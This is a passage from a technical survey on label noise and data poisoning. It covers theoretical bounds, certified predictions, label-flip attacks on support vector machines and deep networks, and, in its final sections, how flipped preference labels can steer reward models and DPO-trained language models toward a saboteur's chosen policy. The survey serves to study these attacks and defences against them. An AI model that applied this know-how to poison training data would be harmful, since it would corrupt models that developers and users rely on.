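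Computation is again the greater obstacle. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gives an efficient method for a broad family of feature distributions. Nasser and Tiegel showed that, without assumptions about the feature distribution, efficient statistical-query algorithms can't guarantee better results than random guessing unless the exponent a is very large.

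### Malicious noise

In Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of malicious noise, the adversary can invent examples. Suppose it controls a share B of the data, and two classifiers disagree on a share p of cases. Clean examples of the disputed cases then make up (1 − B)p of the data. If B is at least that large, the adversary can add a copy of each one with the opposite label, so that the data look the same whichever classifier is right. Any learner will then misjudge at least half of the disputed cases on average under one of the two possible truths. If B is 1%, p can be about 1%, so an error of about 0.5% remains however much data the learner collects.

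For halfspaces the damage need not be much larger than that. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) adapts an efficient algorithm whose error is at most a constant times B when the features follow a log-concave distribution, such as the Gaussian. An adversary who only wants to lower average accuracy therefore does damage roughly proportional to the budget.

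### Poisoning aimed at one case

An adversary can do more damage with the same corruption budget if it knows which case the learner will have to judge next. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied this attack in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, assuming that some classifier in the learner's class is perfect. They proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to V × B, the VC dimension times the corruption budget. The upper bound holds for every distribution of cases. The matching lower bound holds for at least one distribution, and only up to an error of 1%.

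The product arises when, for example, the data contains 100 rare kinds of proof, each making up just under 0.1% of it, and the learner can give each kind its own answer. An adversary who can corrupt 0.1% of the data can rewrite every example of any one kind. The 100 kinds together make up nearly 10% of new proofs, and the adversary can leave the learner guessing on whichever kind comes next. But a single corrupted dataset spoils only one kind, so average accuracy drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. The bound includes every case that an adversary could spoil, even if it could only spoil them one kind at a time. These cases are vulnerable because they are rare, and honest raters might find them easy.

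The defence is to divide the n examples into about 7Bn blocks, train a classifier on each block and take a majority vote. The adversary can alter at most Bn examples, so it can corrupt at most one vote in seven. The majority can then be wrong only where more than a third of the classifiers would have been wrong without the attack. More blocks would reduce the share of corrupted votes further, but each classifier would have less data. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows that learning still succeeds in the long run if the number of altered examples grows more slowly than the dataset, for instance as √n.

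Borderline cases matter when no classifier is perfect. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common for some kind of case, and that the adversary knows how the next one will turn out. The honest labels are almost tied, so the adversary can tip the majority either way by changing on the order of √n of them. A learner with a fixed rule can then be wrong every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved more generally that an adversary can force any such learner to have at least about twice the lowest possible error.

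Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that learners can limit the damage by randomising. The best guaranteed excess error is then about √(V × B), up to logarithmic factors. For V = 1 and a budget B of 1%, √(V × B) is 10%, while V × B is 1%.

Their argument shows why cases near an even split are the weak point. Let p be the probability that a case of one kind is a "yes". A good learner must nearly always answer "no" when p is 40% and "yes" when it is 60%. Its chance of answering "yes" therefore rises from near zero to near one over 20 points, an average of about 10 points for every 2-point increase in p. So somewhere in that range, moving the labels one point up or down changes the learner's answer about a tenth of the time. The adversary knows the outcome and moves the labels in the harmful direction.

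This theorem allows corrupted borderline labels to do more damage than any other theorem here, but it requires an adversary who can tailor the corruption to the outcome of each ambiguous case. Someone who corrupts a dataset once can only reverse the verdict for a whole kind of case, which does little damage when outcomes for that kind are split almost evenly.

### The disagreement region

Balcan and colleagues ask which individual predictions a user can trust when up to a fraction B of the examples may be corrupted. This depends on the disagreement region, which is the set of cases where classifiers that fit the data almost equally well make different predictions.

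Suppose 1,000 proofs are ranked by the size of their worst gap, and proofs 1 to 500 are valid and the rest invalid. The learner knows there is a single cutoff but not where it is. A saboteur may flip up to ten labels, or 1% of the total.

Proof 515 is invalid under the true cutoff of 500 but would be valid under a cutoff of 520. The two cutoffs disagree only on the 20 proofs from 501 to 520. If the saboteur flips ten of those 20 labels, the data contain exactly ten errors under either cutoff. Based on the data alone, the true cutoff could be 500, with ten labels changed to "valid", or 520, with the other ten changed to "invalid". No method can therefore guarantee a correct answer on proof 515.

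The learner can certify that proof 700 is invalid without knowing which labels are corrupt. The true cutoff disagrees with at most ten labels in the corrupted data. Any cutoff that makes proof 700 valid is wrong about all 200 proofs from 501 to 700, and ten flips can hide only ten of those errors, so it disagrees with at least 190 labels and can't be the true cutoff.

Balcan and colleagues proved that this works in general. When the true classifier belongs to the learner's class, the learner can certify exactly the cases where all classifiers within 2B of the true one agree. In the example, that excludes only proofs 481 to 520. To measure how much corruption an answer can withstand, the learner trains twice, once forced to call the new proof valid and once forced to call it invalid. The better-fitting answer is certain to be right up to a corruption level almost exactly equal to the larger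 of the two training error rates.

In this example, a few flips can cast doubt only on cases near the cutoff, because casting doubt on a proof k places beyond it takes about k/2 flips. The saboteur's ten flips can move a best-fitting cutoff by at most 20 places, or 2% of cases, so average accuracy falls only slightly.

The disagreement region can grow with the number of features. For halfspaces through the centre of a d-dimensional ball, it covers at most π√d(2B + e) of the cases, where e allows for sampling error. With 1% corruption, e = 0.1% and nine dimensions, the learner can certify over 80% of cases. With 230 or more dimensions, the formula no longer guarantees that the learner can certify any cases.

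Very flexible classifiers, such as large networks, can often fit the same training data perfectly while giving either answer on a new case, so every new case falls in the disagreement region. The learner in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) therefore guarantees an answer only if at most b examples are corrupt and the true classifier is less complex than a stated level. Complexity might mean the number of times the answer switches along a line, or how close the boundary passes to the new case. The user has to judge whether the true classifier is likely to be that simple.

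Honest mistakes also count toward the corruption budget, because the basic certificate treats every wrong label as corruption. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 ratings, 9% were wrong before anyone tampered with them. A classifier that reverses the verdict on every hard proof differs from the truth on 10% of the ratings, which is within the 18% that 2B allows. The learner therefore can't certify its answer on any hard proof, even with no saboteur. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to data that no classifier fits perfectly, with the weaker guarantee that the learner's confident answer is wrong only if every low-error classifier in its class is wrong too.

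### When a learner can ignore the noise

Noise that varies from case to case may also do no lasting harm. Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved two exact conditions under which such label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. The conditions correspond to hard-to-judge cases and ambiguous cases.

If every case has a definite right answer, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged as long as the right label remains the most common one for each case. Raters may be wrong 5% of the time on one proof and 45% on another, and may err in only one direction. If the right answers can be uncertain, the best classifier is guaranteed to stay the same only when the noise is symmetric for each case x. The flip rate ρ(x) may still vary between cases, but within each case it must be the same for a "yes" as for a "no". The formula for uniform noise then holds for each case, with 1 − 2ρ(x) as the factor.

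Ambiguous cases are therefore more sensitive to bias. In the earlier example, raters who passed 30% of invalid proofs and failed 10% of valid ones reversed the verdict on proofs whose chance of being valid was between a third and a half. On proofs with a definite right answer, the same raters would give the right label at least 70% of the time, so no verdict would change.

Both conditions are stricter than the one in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, which requires the two flip rates to sum to less than one. If raters pass 60% of invalid proofs of some kind and fail 30% of valid ones, the rates sum to 0.9, and the labels still carry information. But most of the invalid proofs are labeled "valid", so a learner that treats the labels as correct gets them wrong. It would need to know or estimate the rates to recover the true labels.

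The earlier bound based on relative signal strength implies that taking labels at face value is close to the best strategy where the noise hasn't reversed the verdict. The 2024 paper also covers signals that fade gradually toward zero, as in Tsybakov's model. In that case, the only error that more labels can't remove is the share of cases with a reversed verdict, but the remaining error shrinks more slowly. If the share of cases with a signal below κ is proportional to κ, halving the remaining error takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with four times when the signal has a fixed minimum.

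This result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the noise-ignoring learner in the proof finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, which can take too long for halfspaces. A learner that ignores the noise but minimises the hinge loss has no such guarantee.

### From adversaries to ordinary raters

Worst-case theorems describe the noise that would hurt a learner most, but raters don't choose their mistakes to do that. Zhu and colleagues tested their approach on the human labels for CIFAR-10, using a version that keeps a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. In that version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They took features from a network pretrained on images without labels and fitted a halfspace-type classifier to the noisy labels without correcting for the noise. It reached 95.7% accuracy, only three points below its score with the workers' majority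 labels. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained features, since a network trained from scratch on the same labels overfitted them.

They estimate that the errors reversed the verdict on at most 4% of images, even though 40% of the labels were wrong. A worst-case bound can't predict a figure like that. The targeted-poisoning bound is no more informative for large networks, because their VC dimension V is so large that V × B exceeds one even when the budget B is tiny.

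The theorems' assumptions about raters can also be too optimistic. Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions both assume that the majority is right. Raters who share a blind spot can produce a wrong majority without any adversary, and no theorem gives the frequency of such errors. Zhu and colleagues could estimate the share of reversed verdicts because CIFAR-10 also has clean labels, so they could train a second classifier on those and compare it with the first. Clean labels are hard to obtain for proofs that honest experts can barely judge.

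## Is a wrong label worse near the boundary or far from it?

In experiments by Oyen and colleagues, wrong labels far from the true boundary lowered accuracy the most, because they led the network to learn a second, false boundary. Their abstract could be read as saying that wrong labels near the boundary do the most harm, since it warns that accuracy can drop even at low noise rates "when the noise distribution targets decision boundaries".

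The team generated points in a plane from up to ten Gaussian clusters, one per class. Some clusters overlapped and others were well separated. Because the team had chosen the clusters' formulas, they knew the exact probability of each class at every point. The training and test sets each had 100 points per class. The team raised the share of wrong training labels from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At each step they trained a small network from five random initializations and scored it on correctly labelled test points.

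Which labels get flipped depends on the ratio between the probability of a point's true class and that of its most likely wrong class. With two classes and a true-class probability of p, this ratio is p/(1 − p), which is 1.2 when p is 55% and 19 when p is 95%. The GapMin condition mostly flips the labels of points with low ratios, which are near the boundary, while GapMax mostly flips those of points with high ratios, which are deep inside a class. Both conditions change the label to the most likely wrong class.

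GapMax noise significantly lowered accuracy at rates of 10% and 20%, while uniform noise at the same rates had little effect. GapMax was also the most harmful noise type at low rates in a five-dimensional version with up to 50 classes, though the differences between noise types shrank as the number of classes grew.

In a further condition, every point was equally likely to have its label flipped, but the new label was usually a plausible one for that point. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy under noise that depended only on class, so the extra damage seems to come from which points are mislabeled rather than which wrong labels they get.

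When flipped labels are concentrated in one region inside a class, the wrong label becomes the most common one there, and the network learns a new boundary around that region. Near the true boundary, both labels are already common, so the same number of flips mostly shifts or blurs the existing boundary.

With two classes, Oyen and colleagues' model gives the same thresholds as the earlier table, so borderline verdicts are still the easiest to reverse. Oyen and colleagues claim that flipping labels far from the boundary is the worst case, based on experiments rather than a proof.

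### Flips against support vector machines

Researchers had seen the same pattern ten years earlier in support vector machines, which are halfspaces fitted with the hinge loss. A kernel lets them draw curved boundaries as well. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) was a preliminary study of how well these classifiers withstand deliberately corrupted labels.

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) compares four ways of choosing which labels to flip. The first picks labels at random. The second starts with the cases nearest the boundary, like a careless labeller who gets hard cases wrong. The third starts with the cases farthest from the boundary, like a malicious labeller who deliberately gets easy cases wrong. The fourth is an optimised attack called ALFA.

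They trained the machines on 200 examples from each of ten standard datasets and repeated every experiment 60 times. The table shows how many labels each method had to flip before the machine did no better than guessing, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Which labels to flip | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Farthest first | 28% | 17% |
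| ALFA | 27% | 11% |

Flips near the boundary did less damage per flip than random ones. On average, a machine with a straight boundary still did better than guessing after 70% of the labels had been flipped, nearest first, because the remaining correct labels were all far from the boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute this to the machines' "soft margin", which tolerates some cases on the wrong side of the boundary. The hinge loss also adds little for a wrong label close to the boundary.

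The "dna" dataset was a partial exception. With a straight boundary and 100 training examples, farthest-first had to flip 51% of the labels, against 48% for nearest-first and 43% for random flipping. With 200 examples, farthest-first went back to needing fewer flips than nearest-first, but it still needed more than random flipping.

ALFA looks for wrong labels that the original classifier fits as badly as possible but that a new classifier could fit well. The first requirement favours cases far from the original boundary, and the second favours wrong labels consistent enough for a single new boundary to fit them all. Farthest-first ignores the second requirement, which probably explains why it needed more flips than ALFA when the boundary could curve. In one test on artificial data, flipping 20 of 100 labels with ALFA raised the error of a classifier with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4%,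 while flipping 20 at random hardly changed it.

ALFA's formula lets the attacker assign a different cost or risk to each label, but Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set every cost to one in their experiments, so all flips counted equally. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) keeps equal costs for its further attacks and assumes that the attacker knows the learning method and all the training data. A real saboteur might find flips far from the boundary riskier, because anyone who rechecks an easy case will notice that its label is wrong.

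### Deep networks and graphs

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) extended such attacks to deep networks with many classes. The method trains a network on correct labels for 120 rounds and keeps a running score of how well each possible label fits each image. It then selects the images with the worst-fitting alternative labels and gives each one the label that fits it worst. In the paper's illustrations, the mislabeled images lie in clusters far from the boundaries.

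The BadLabel paper compares BadLabel noise with uniform noise and with instance-dependent noise, which it describes as concentrated near the boundaries. The table shows the best accuracy that a standard network reached during training at two noise rates.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.2% | 79.9% | 61.4% | 51.2% |
| Near the boundary | 85.4% | 78.9% | 70.1% | 62.5% |
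| BadLabel | 76.8% | 58.8% | 56.8% | 35.4% |

On CIFAR-10, noise near the boundary did about as much harm as uniform noise, and on CIFAR-100 it did much less. BadLabel did the most harm in every column. But it also chose different wrong labels from the other two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks learned BadLabel's wrong labels before the correct ones, whereas they usually learn correct labels first. This defeats methods that suspect any label the network fits poorly. One such method, DivideMix, reached 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40% uniform noise, 85.8% under noise near the boundary and 58.4% under BadLabel. Errors near the boundary were clearly worse for DivideMix than evenly spread ones.

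Oyen and colleagues found something similar on photographs. They made the label flips depend on the distance between an image's visual code and the average codes of neighbouring classes, so images that resemble another class were presumably flipped more often. At a noise rate of 40% with two possible wrong labels per class, four methods for handling noise scored 2 to 8 percentage points lower than when the flips didn't depend on the individual image. At 20%, the difference was about a point or less. They didn't test photographs with the flips placed far from the boundary.

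Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent test, in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*. They studied graph neural networks, which classify an item using its own features and those of the items linked to it. The ten datasets included research papers, books and web pages. To corrupt the hard cases, they trained a network on the correct labels, then flipped labels mostly on items where it gave the correct label a low probability. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, label the items from their text, and used its mistakes as another kind of noise. On each dataset, they set every type of noise to the language model's error rate, which ranged from 25% to 58%.

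These are the averages over the ten datasets for GraphSAGE, the network that held up best overall.

| Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 76.4% |
| Uniform noise | 69.0% |
| Flips on hard cases | 69.3% |
| Language model's mistakes | 59.7% |

Flipping the labels of hard cases did less harm than uniform noise on four datasets and more on six. Kim and colleagues conclude that corrupting hard-to-classify items "does not necessarily impose a greater burden on the model". They suggest that these items already lie in an uncertain region, so flipping their labels changes little. But the experiment may understate how much the location of the flips matters, because the network that chose them was overconfident about most items, making its probabilities a poor guide to which ones were hard.

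Of the six kinds of noise, the language model's mistakes did the most harm on seven of the ten datasets. They also tended to recur on items that the network was unsure about, so hard cases alone can't explain the difference. Unlike the other kinds of noise, they were concentrated on a few plausible wrong answers. For example, the model labelled the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East" when the correct category was "World". A network can learn a rule from mistakes like this one. Across the datasets, accuracy was lower when the errors were concentrated on fewer wrong categories.

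Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, found that label mistakes near class boundaries raised a dataset's difficulty score less than random mistakes did. However, they measured the score without training a classifier on the corrupted labels.

### What a reversed verdict costs

Most of this pattern follows from the formula given earlier for ambiguous cases, in which reversing a verdict that is right with probability p lowers accuracy on those cases by |2p − 1|. The loss is 10 percentage points when p is 55% and 90 points when p is 95%.

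Suppose the cases in two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, centred one unit to either side of the boundary. The best classifier is right about 84% of the time. Suppose also that someone can flip a tenth of the labels, and that the learner has plenty of data and predicts the majority label at every location. In the tenth of cases nearest the boundary, the best classifier is right 55% of the time on average. Flipping all of their labels reverses every prediction there but lowers overall accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point. In the farthest tenth, the best classifier is right 99.5% of the time, so flipping all the labels lowers overall accuracy by 9.9 points.

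Flips spread evenly over all the cases would reverse no verdicts, so for this ideal learner even the flips near the boundary do slightly more harm than uniform noise. Support vector machines behaved differently because they fit one boundary to all the data instead of following local majorities. A few random flips far from that boundary can move it more than many flips beside it.

#### Flipping more labels than necessary

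Flipping every label near the boundary uses more flips than are needed to reverse the majority. By the earlier thresholds, flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels reverses a 55% majority if every flip hits a majority label. Nearest-first flips the minority labels too, so it uses about 20 times as many flips for the same result. For a 95% majority, the minimum is about 45% of the labels, so flipping all of them uses only about twice as many.

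A more careful saboteur would flip p − ½ of the labels and lower accuracy by 2p − 1, which is twice as much. So for ambiguous cases, each 1% of labels flipped lowers accuracy by 2 points, however close the cases are to the boundary. Nearer the boundary, it takes fewer flips to change the verdict, but a wrong verdict lowers accuracy proportionally less. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite an older worst-case bound with the same factor of two, in which an adversary who flips a share B of the labels can force an error rate of at least 2B.

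For a hard-to-judge case, the threshold is just as low, but a reversed verdict lowers accuracy by 1 instead of |2p − 1|. If honest judges are right 55% of the time, flipping 5% of the labels is enough to lower accuracy on those cases by 100 points, or 20 points for each 1% flipped.

The table shows the accuracy lost on each kind of case, in percentage points, for each 1% of its labels flipped. The first column is the share of honest labels that match the majority answer. The careful saboteur flips only those labels, and just enough of them to change the majority answer.

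| Honest majority | Ambiguous, all labels flipped | Ambiguous, careful saboteur | Hard to judge, all labels flipped | Hard to judge, careful saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 77% | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

BadLabel's results on CIFAR-10 are close to the 1 in the bottom row. At noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the standard network's best accuracy was 77, 59, 40 and 18%, so it lost about one point for every 1% of labels corrupted. Drory and colleagues found the same rate when they corrupted whole clusters of handwritten digits. Like that attack, BadLabel probably flipped more labels in each region than necessary.

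#### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested hard-to-judge cases, where the last column of the table predicts the most damage. In all of them, researchers flipped some of the labels in a set they treated as correct. In the synthetic data, borderline cases were ambiguous because the classes overlapped. In the photographs and graphs, "near the boundary" meant that a classifier found a case difficult, although its original label was usually right. If all the labels on some kind of case are right, half of them must be flipped to reverse the majority, however close the cases are to a classifier's boundary. If 45% of honest graders already misjudge a proof, far fewer labels need to be flipped.

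The number of borderline cases also limits the damage. In the bell-curve example, a saboteur who chooses carefully can reverse every verdict in the tenth of cases nearest the boundary by corrupting only about 0.5% of all labels. A saboteur who can corrupt 10% of labels has to use the rest elsewhere or waste them. If the cases in that tenth had definite answers and honest judges were right 55% of the time, the same 0.5% of labels would lower overall accuracy by 10 points instead of 1. A saboteur who can corrupt many labels could do more harm by also targeting easy cases, for example by reversing half of all verdicts instead of a tenth.

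### When errors near the boundary are harmless

Errors on ambiguous cases may do no harm, even when they are common. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, proved this for an annotator whose answers follow the true class probabilities. For example, if 95% of tumours with a certain appearance are malignant, the annotator calls a random 95% of them malignant and the rest benign.

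This annotator's label differs from the true diagnosis for 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of tumours in the first group, and for 49.5% of tumours with a 55% chance of being malignant. But the two kinds of error are equally common. In the first group, 4.75% of tumours are malignant but labelled benign, and 4.75% are benign but labelled malignant. The annotator's labels therefore have the same statistical relationship to the features as the true labels, and a classifier trained on them has the same expected error rate as one trained on the true labels, whatever the size of the dataset.

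Ahfock and McLachlan illustrate this with a two-dimensional version of the two bell curves described above. In their sample of 500 cases, 24% of the annotator's labels were wrong, with the errors clustered around the boundary. On average, those errors did no damage. Under the rule given earlier for uniform noise, the same error rate spread evenly would require about 3.7 times as many labels.

Several imperfect labels per case can even be worth more than one true label. If m annotators label every case, Ahfock and McLachlan show that their votes are worth

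m(1 + α) / (m + α)

times as much as the true labels for fitting a logistic regression. The number α measures how closely the group's votes follow the true probabilities. Seven clinicians had judged 76 colonoscopy videos, and the estimate of α from their votes was about 5.5. By the formula, seven votes on each video are therefore worth about 3.6 times as much as one true diagnosis. The votes also show how uncertain a case is, while a single true diagnosis gives only one outcome.

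The model can't produce a value below one, so it rules out labels that are less useful than the truth. It also assumes that annotators are similarly skilled, that none is malicious and that errors on different cases are independent. Most importantly, it assumes that the average vote equals the true probability. That may be reasonable for tumours whose appearance leaves the diagnosis open. But an invalid proof that 40% of mathematicians accept doesn't have a 40% chance of being valid, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply when a saboteur pushes the votes in one direction.

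### Spreading errors to make a classifier fragile

The comparison changes again if damage means vulnerability to small changes in a case. A classifier's adversarial risk is the chance that someone can make it give a wrong answer by slightly altering a new case, such as by changing a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, studied how wrong labels affect this risk when a classifier memorises its entire training set.

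Each memorised error creates a small pocket in which the classifier gives the wrong answer. Any case close enough to a pocket is vulnerable, even if the classifier normally gets it right. Wrong labels make the most cases vulnerable when they are spread over all the places where cases are common.

Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise produces at least half the adversarial risk of the most damaging placement of wrong labels. This holds if that placement puts a substantial share of cases at risk, the attacker can alter cases twice as much under uniform noise, and the training set under uniform noise is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its size. The larger training set is needed because random flips sometimes land in places that already have a wrong label, so it takes more flips to cover the rest. The comparison therefore allows somewhat more wrong labels under uniform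 noise.

In a second result, half of all cases belong to a few common kinds and half to a very large number of rare kinds. Uniform noise at some rate makes any classifier that memorises the data vulnerable on a substantial share of cases. If the same number of errors falls only on the rare half, some classifier can memorise every label and still have very low adversarial risk. Most of the rare kinds never appear in the training set, so the errors create pockets near only a few of them.

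The theory requires far too much data to explain what happens in practice. For handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their general bound would require around 10^784 examples, but the effect is already visible with 50,000. They think each memorised error affects a larger area than the proof assumes because of how networks generalise.

They also trained networks on the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the majority vote of three workers for CIFAR-10. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Uniform noise at the same rates made the networks more vulnerable than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. The images that people mislabeled tended to be unusual, which fits the result about rare cases.

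Wei and colleagues had found that human errors usually lowered ordinary accuracy more than artificial errors made without regard to the individual image. The same human labels can therefore look worse than artificial noise when measured by accuracy and better when measured by adversarial risk. But rare cases are not the same as borderline cases, so the adversarial-risk results don't directly show whether a wrong label is worse near the boundary or far from it.

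### The studies side by side

In the last column of the table, "equal budget" means that the study compared different placements at the same share of wrong labels.

| Study | Where the wrong labels went | What it measured | Which did more harm | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyen and colleagues, synthetic data | Near the boundary, far from it, or evenly spread | Accuracy of a small network | Far from the boundary | Yes |
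| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert | Nearest first, farthest first, random, or optimised | Error rate, and flips needed to reduce a classifier to guessing | Optimised or farthest first; nearest first did least | Yes for error rates; the flips needed compare budgets at equal damage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Far from the boundary, near it, or evenly spread | Accuracy of deep image classifiers | Far from the boundary | Yes, but the choice of wrong label also differed |
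| Kim and colleagues | Hard cases, evenly spread, or a language model's own mistakes | Accuracy of graph networks | The language model's mistakes; hard cases and even spread were about equal | Yes |
| Marks and colleagues | Near the boundary or at random | Difficulty score of a dataset | Random | Yes |
| Ahfock and McLachlan | Mostly near the boundary, following the true probabilities | Expected error compared with true labels | Neither; the errors were harmless | No, the comparison was with true labels |
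| Paleka and Sanyal, uniform noise and poisoning | Evenly spread or wherever they do most harm | Adversarial risk | Poisoning, by at most a factor of about two | No, uniform noise had more wrong labels |
| Paleka and Sanyal, rare cases and human errors | Evenly spread, on rare cases, or where people made mistakes | Adversarial risk | Evenly spread | Yes |

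## What do wrong comparisons do to models trained on preferences?

Wrong labels on close comparisons tend to reverse the order of the two scores a reward model learns to give, while wrong labels on clear comparisons usually shrink the gap between the scores without changing their order.

### Disagreement that the model expects

The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a reward r. The probability that a rater prefers output y to output z depends only on the gap between their rewards:

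P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train a reward model to assign the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimising the sum of −log σ(gap) over all comparisons, where each gap is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer y, the best-fitting gap is log(p/(1 − p)).

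With a gap of 0.2, the model predicts that 45 raters out of 100 will choose the worse output. If 45 do, the fitted gap is 0.2 and their choices do no harm, much like the annotators' errors in Ahfock and McLachlan's theorem, which followed the true class probabilities. Those 45 choices show that the pair is close. If a developer deleted them as mistakes, the remaining 55 votes would be unanimous and the fitted gap would grow without limit. Disagreement distorts the rewards only when its rate differs from the rate the true gap implies.

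However, an ambiguous pair gets the same fitted gap as a hard-to-judge pair if raters split the same way on both. If 55% of raters choose the funnier of two jokes, and 55% of mathematicians choose a valid proof over one with a hidden division by zero, both pairs get a gap of 0.2. That gap understates the difference between the proofs, even when nobody has corrupted the data.

### Two pairs with 10% of labels corrupted

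The table compares a close pair, with a gap of 0.2, and a clear pair, with a gap of 3. For each pair, it shows the share of labels that favour the better output and the gap that a reward model would fit to those labels.

| | Close pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 55.0%, gap 0.20 | 95.3%, gap 3.00 |
| 10% flipped at random | 54.0%, gap 0.16 | 86.2%, gap 1.83 |
| 10% replaced with wrong labels | 49.5%, gap −0.02 | 85.7%, gap 1.79 |

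Replacing 10% of the labels reverses the order of the close pair, because 10% is just above the 9% threshold for an honest accuracy of 55%. The clear pair keeps its order, but its gap shrinks by 1.2, while the close pair's gap moves by only 0.2. This is because the fitted gap changes at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)) as p changes, so one percentage point moves it by 0.04 on the close pair and by 0.22 on the clear one.

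Random flips at a rate ε below 50% shrink the gaps between rewards without reversing them. Even if honest raters are unanimous, the fitted gap can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at 10% noise and 0.4 at 40%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* by training a reward model on noisy ratings of a single pair. The probability it gave to the better output settled near 1 − ε.

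A developer who uses the rewards to pick the best of several outputs needs only their order, but training a language model on the rewards also uses the gaps between them. In the standard method, a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the ideal result multiplies the starting odds between two outputs by e^(gap/β). With β = 1, corruption lowers the factor on the better output's odds from 20 to 6 for the clear pair and from 1.22 to 0.98 for the close pair. The close pair's drop hardly matters for the two jokes, but for the two proofs it means that training slightly favours the one with the hidden error.

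### What one flipped comparison does

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If an output's reward determines how much training should raise its probability, then how much training has raised it can stand in for the reward. DPO calculates this implied reward as β times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability has changed, and adjusts the language model until the gaps between implied rewards fit the recorded choices.

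Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what a single flip does to this training in the log-linear case, where a fixed list of features describes each output and training changes only the weights on those features. Let v be the better output's features minus the worse output's, and let p be the probability that the current model gives to the correct choice. A correct label pushes the weights in the direction of v with a force of β(1 − p), while a wrong label pushes them in the opposite direction with a force of βp. A flip removes the correct push and adds the wrong one, so it changes the total force by

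β(1 − p) + βp = β

times v, whatever the value of p. If the model gives the correct choice 55%, a flip removes a push of 0.45β and adds an opposing push of 0.55β. At 95%, it removes 0.05β and adds 0.95β. The force of a flip therefore doesn't depend on how close the comparison is, only on how much the two outputs differ in their features.

Two outputs can have almost equal rewards because they are almost identical, or because they have different strengths that balance. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus warmth. If one reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are equal but their features are 0.85 apart. Two drafts of a single reply might both score 0.50 for warmth, with 0.50 and 0.55 for accuracy. Their rewards are also close, but their features are only 0.05 apart, so flipping the preference label on the contrasting replies has 17 times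 the effect of flipping it on the drafts.

Comparisons between contrasting replies are therefore both borderline and influential. If a saboteur always labels the warmer reply as better, the model gives more weight to warmth and less to accuracy, which also changes its scores on uncorrupted comparisons. Flipping the labels on near-identical drafts has almost no effect on the model, even though raters find those comparisons just as hard.

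The result also holds for reward models that are linear in fixed features. In a full language model, training also changes the features, so the effect of a flipped comparison depends on the model's current state, and the simple rule is only a guide.

### How few flips are enough

Yang and colleagues also considered a saboteur who wants training to end at a particular target policy, a language model with behaviour the saboteur has chosen. At the target, the honest labels push the weights away with a certain total force, which the flips have to cancel. The proof assumes that no output's feature vector is longer than 1, so the vectors of two outputs differ by at most 2 and one flip contributes at most 2β. The number of flips needed is therefore at least the total force divided by 2β. Finding the smallest sufficient set of flips is computationally hard in general, and some targets cannot be reached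 because no combination of the available feature differences adds up to the required push.

For a single pair with many ratings, the same calculation gives the earlier threshold of p − ½. Each flip pushes equally hard on a close pair and a clear pair with the same feature difference, but the close pair starts much nearer to a reversal.

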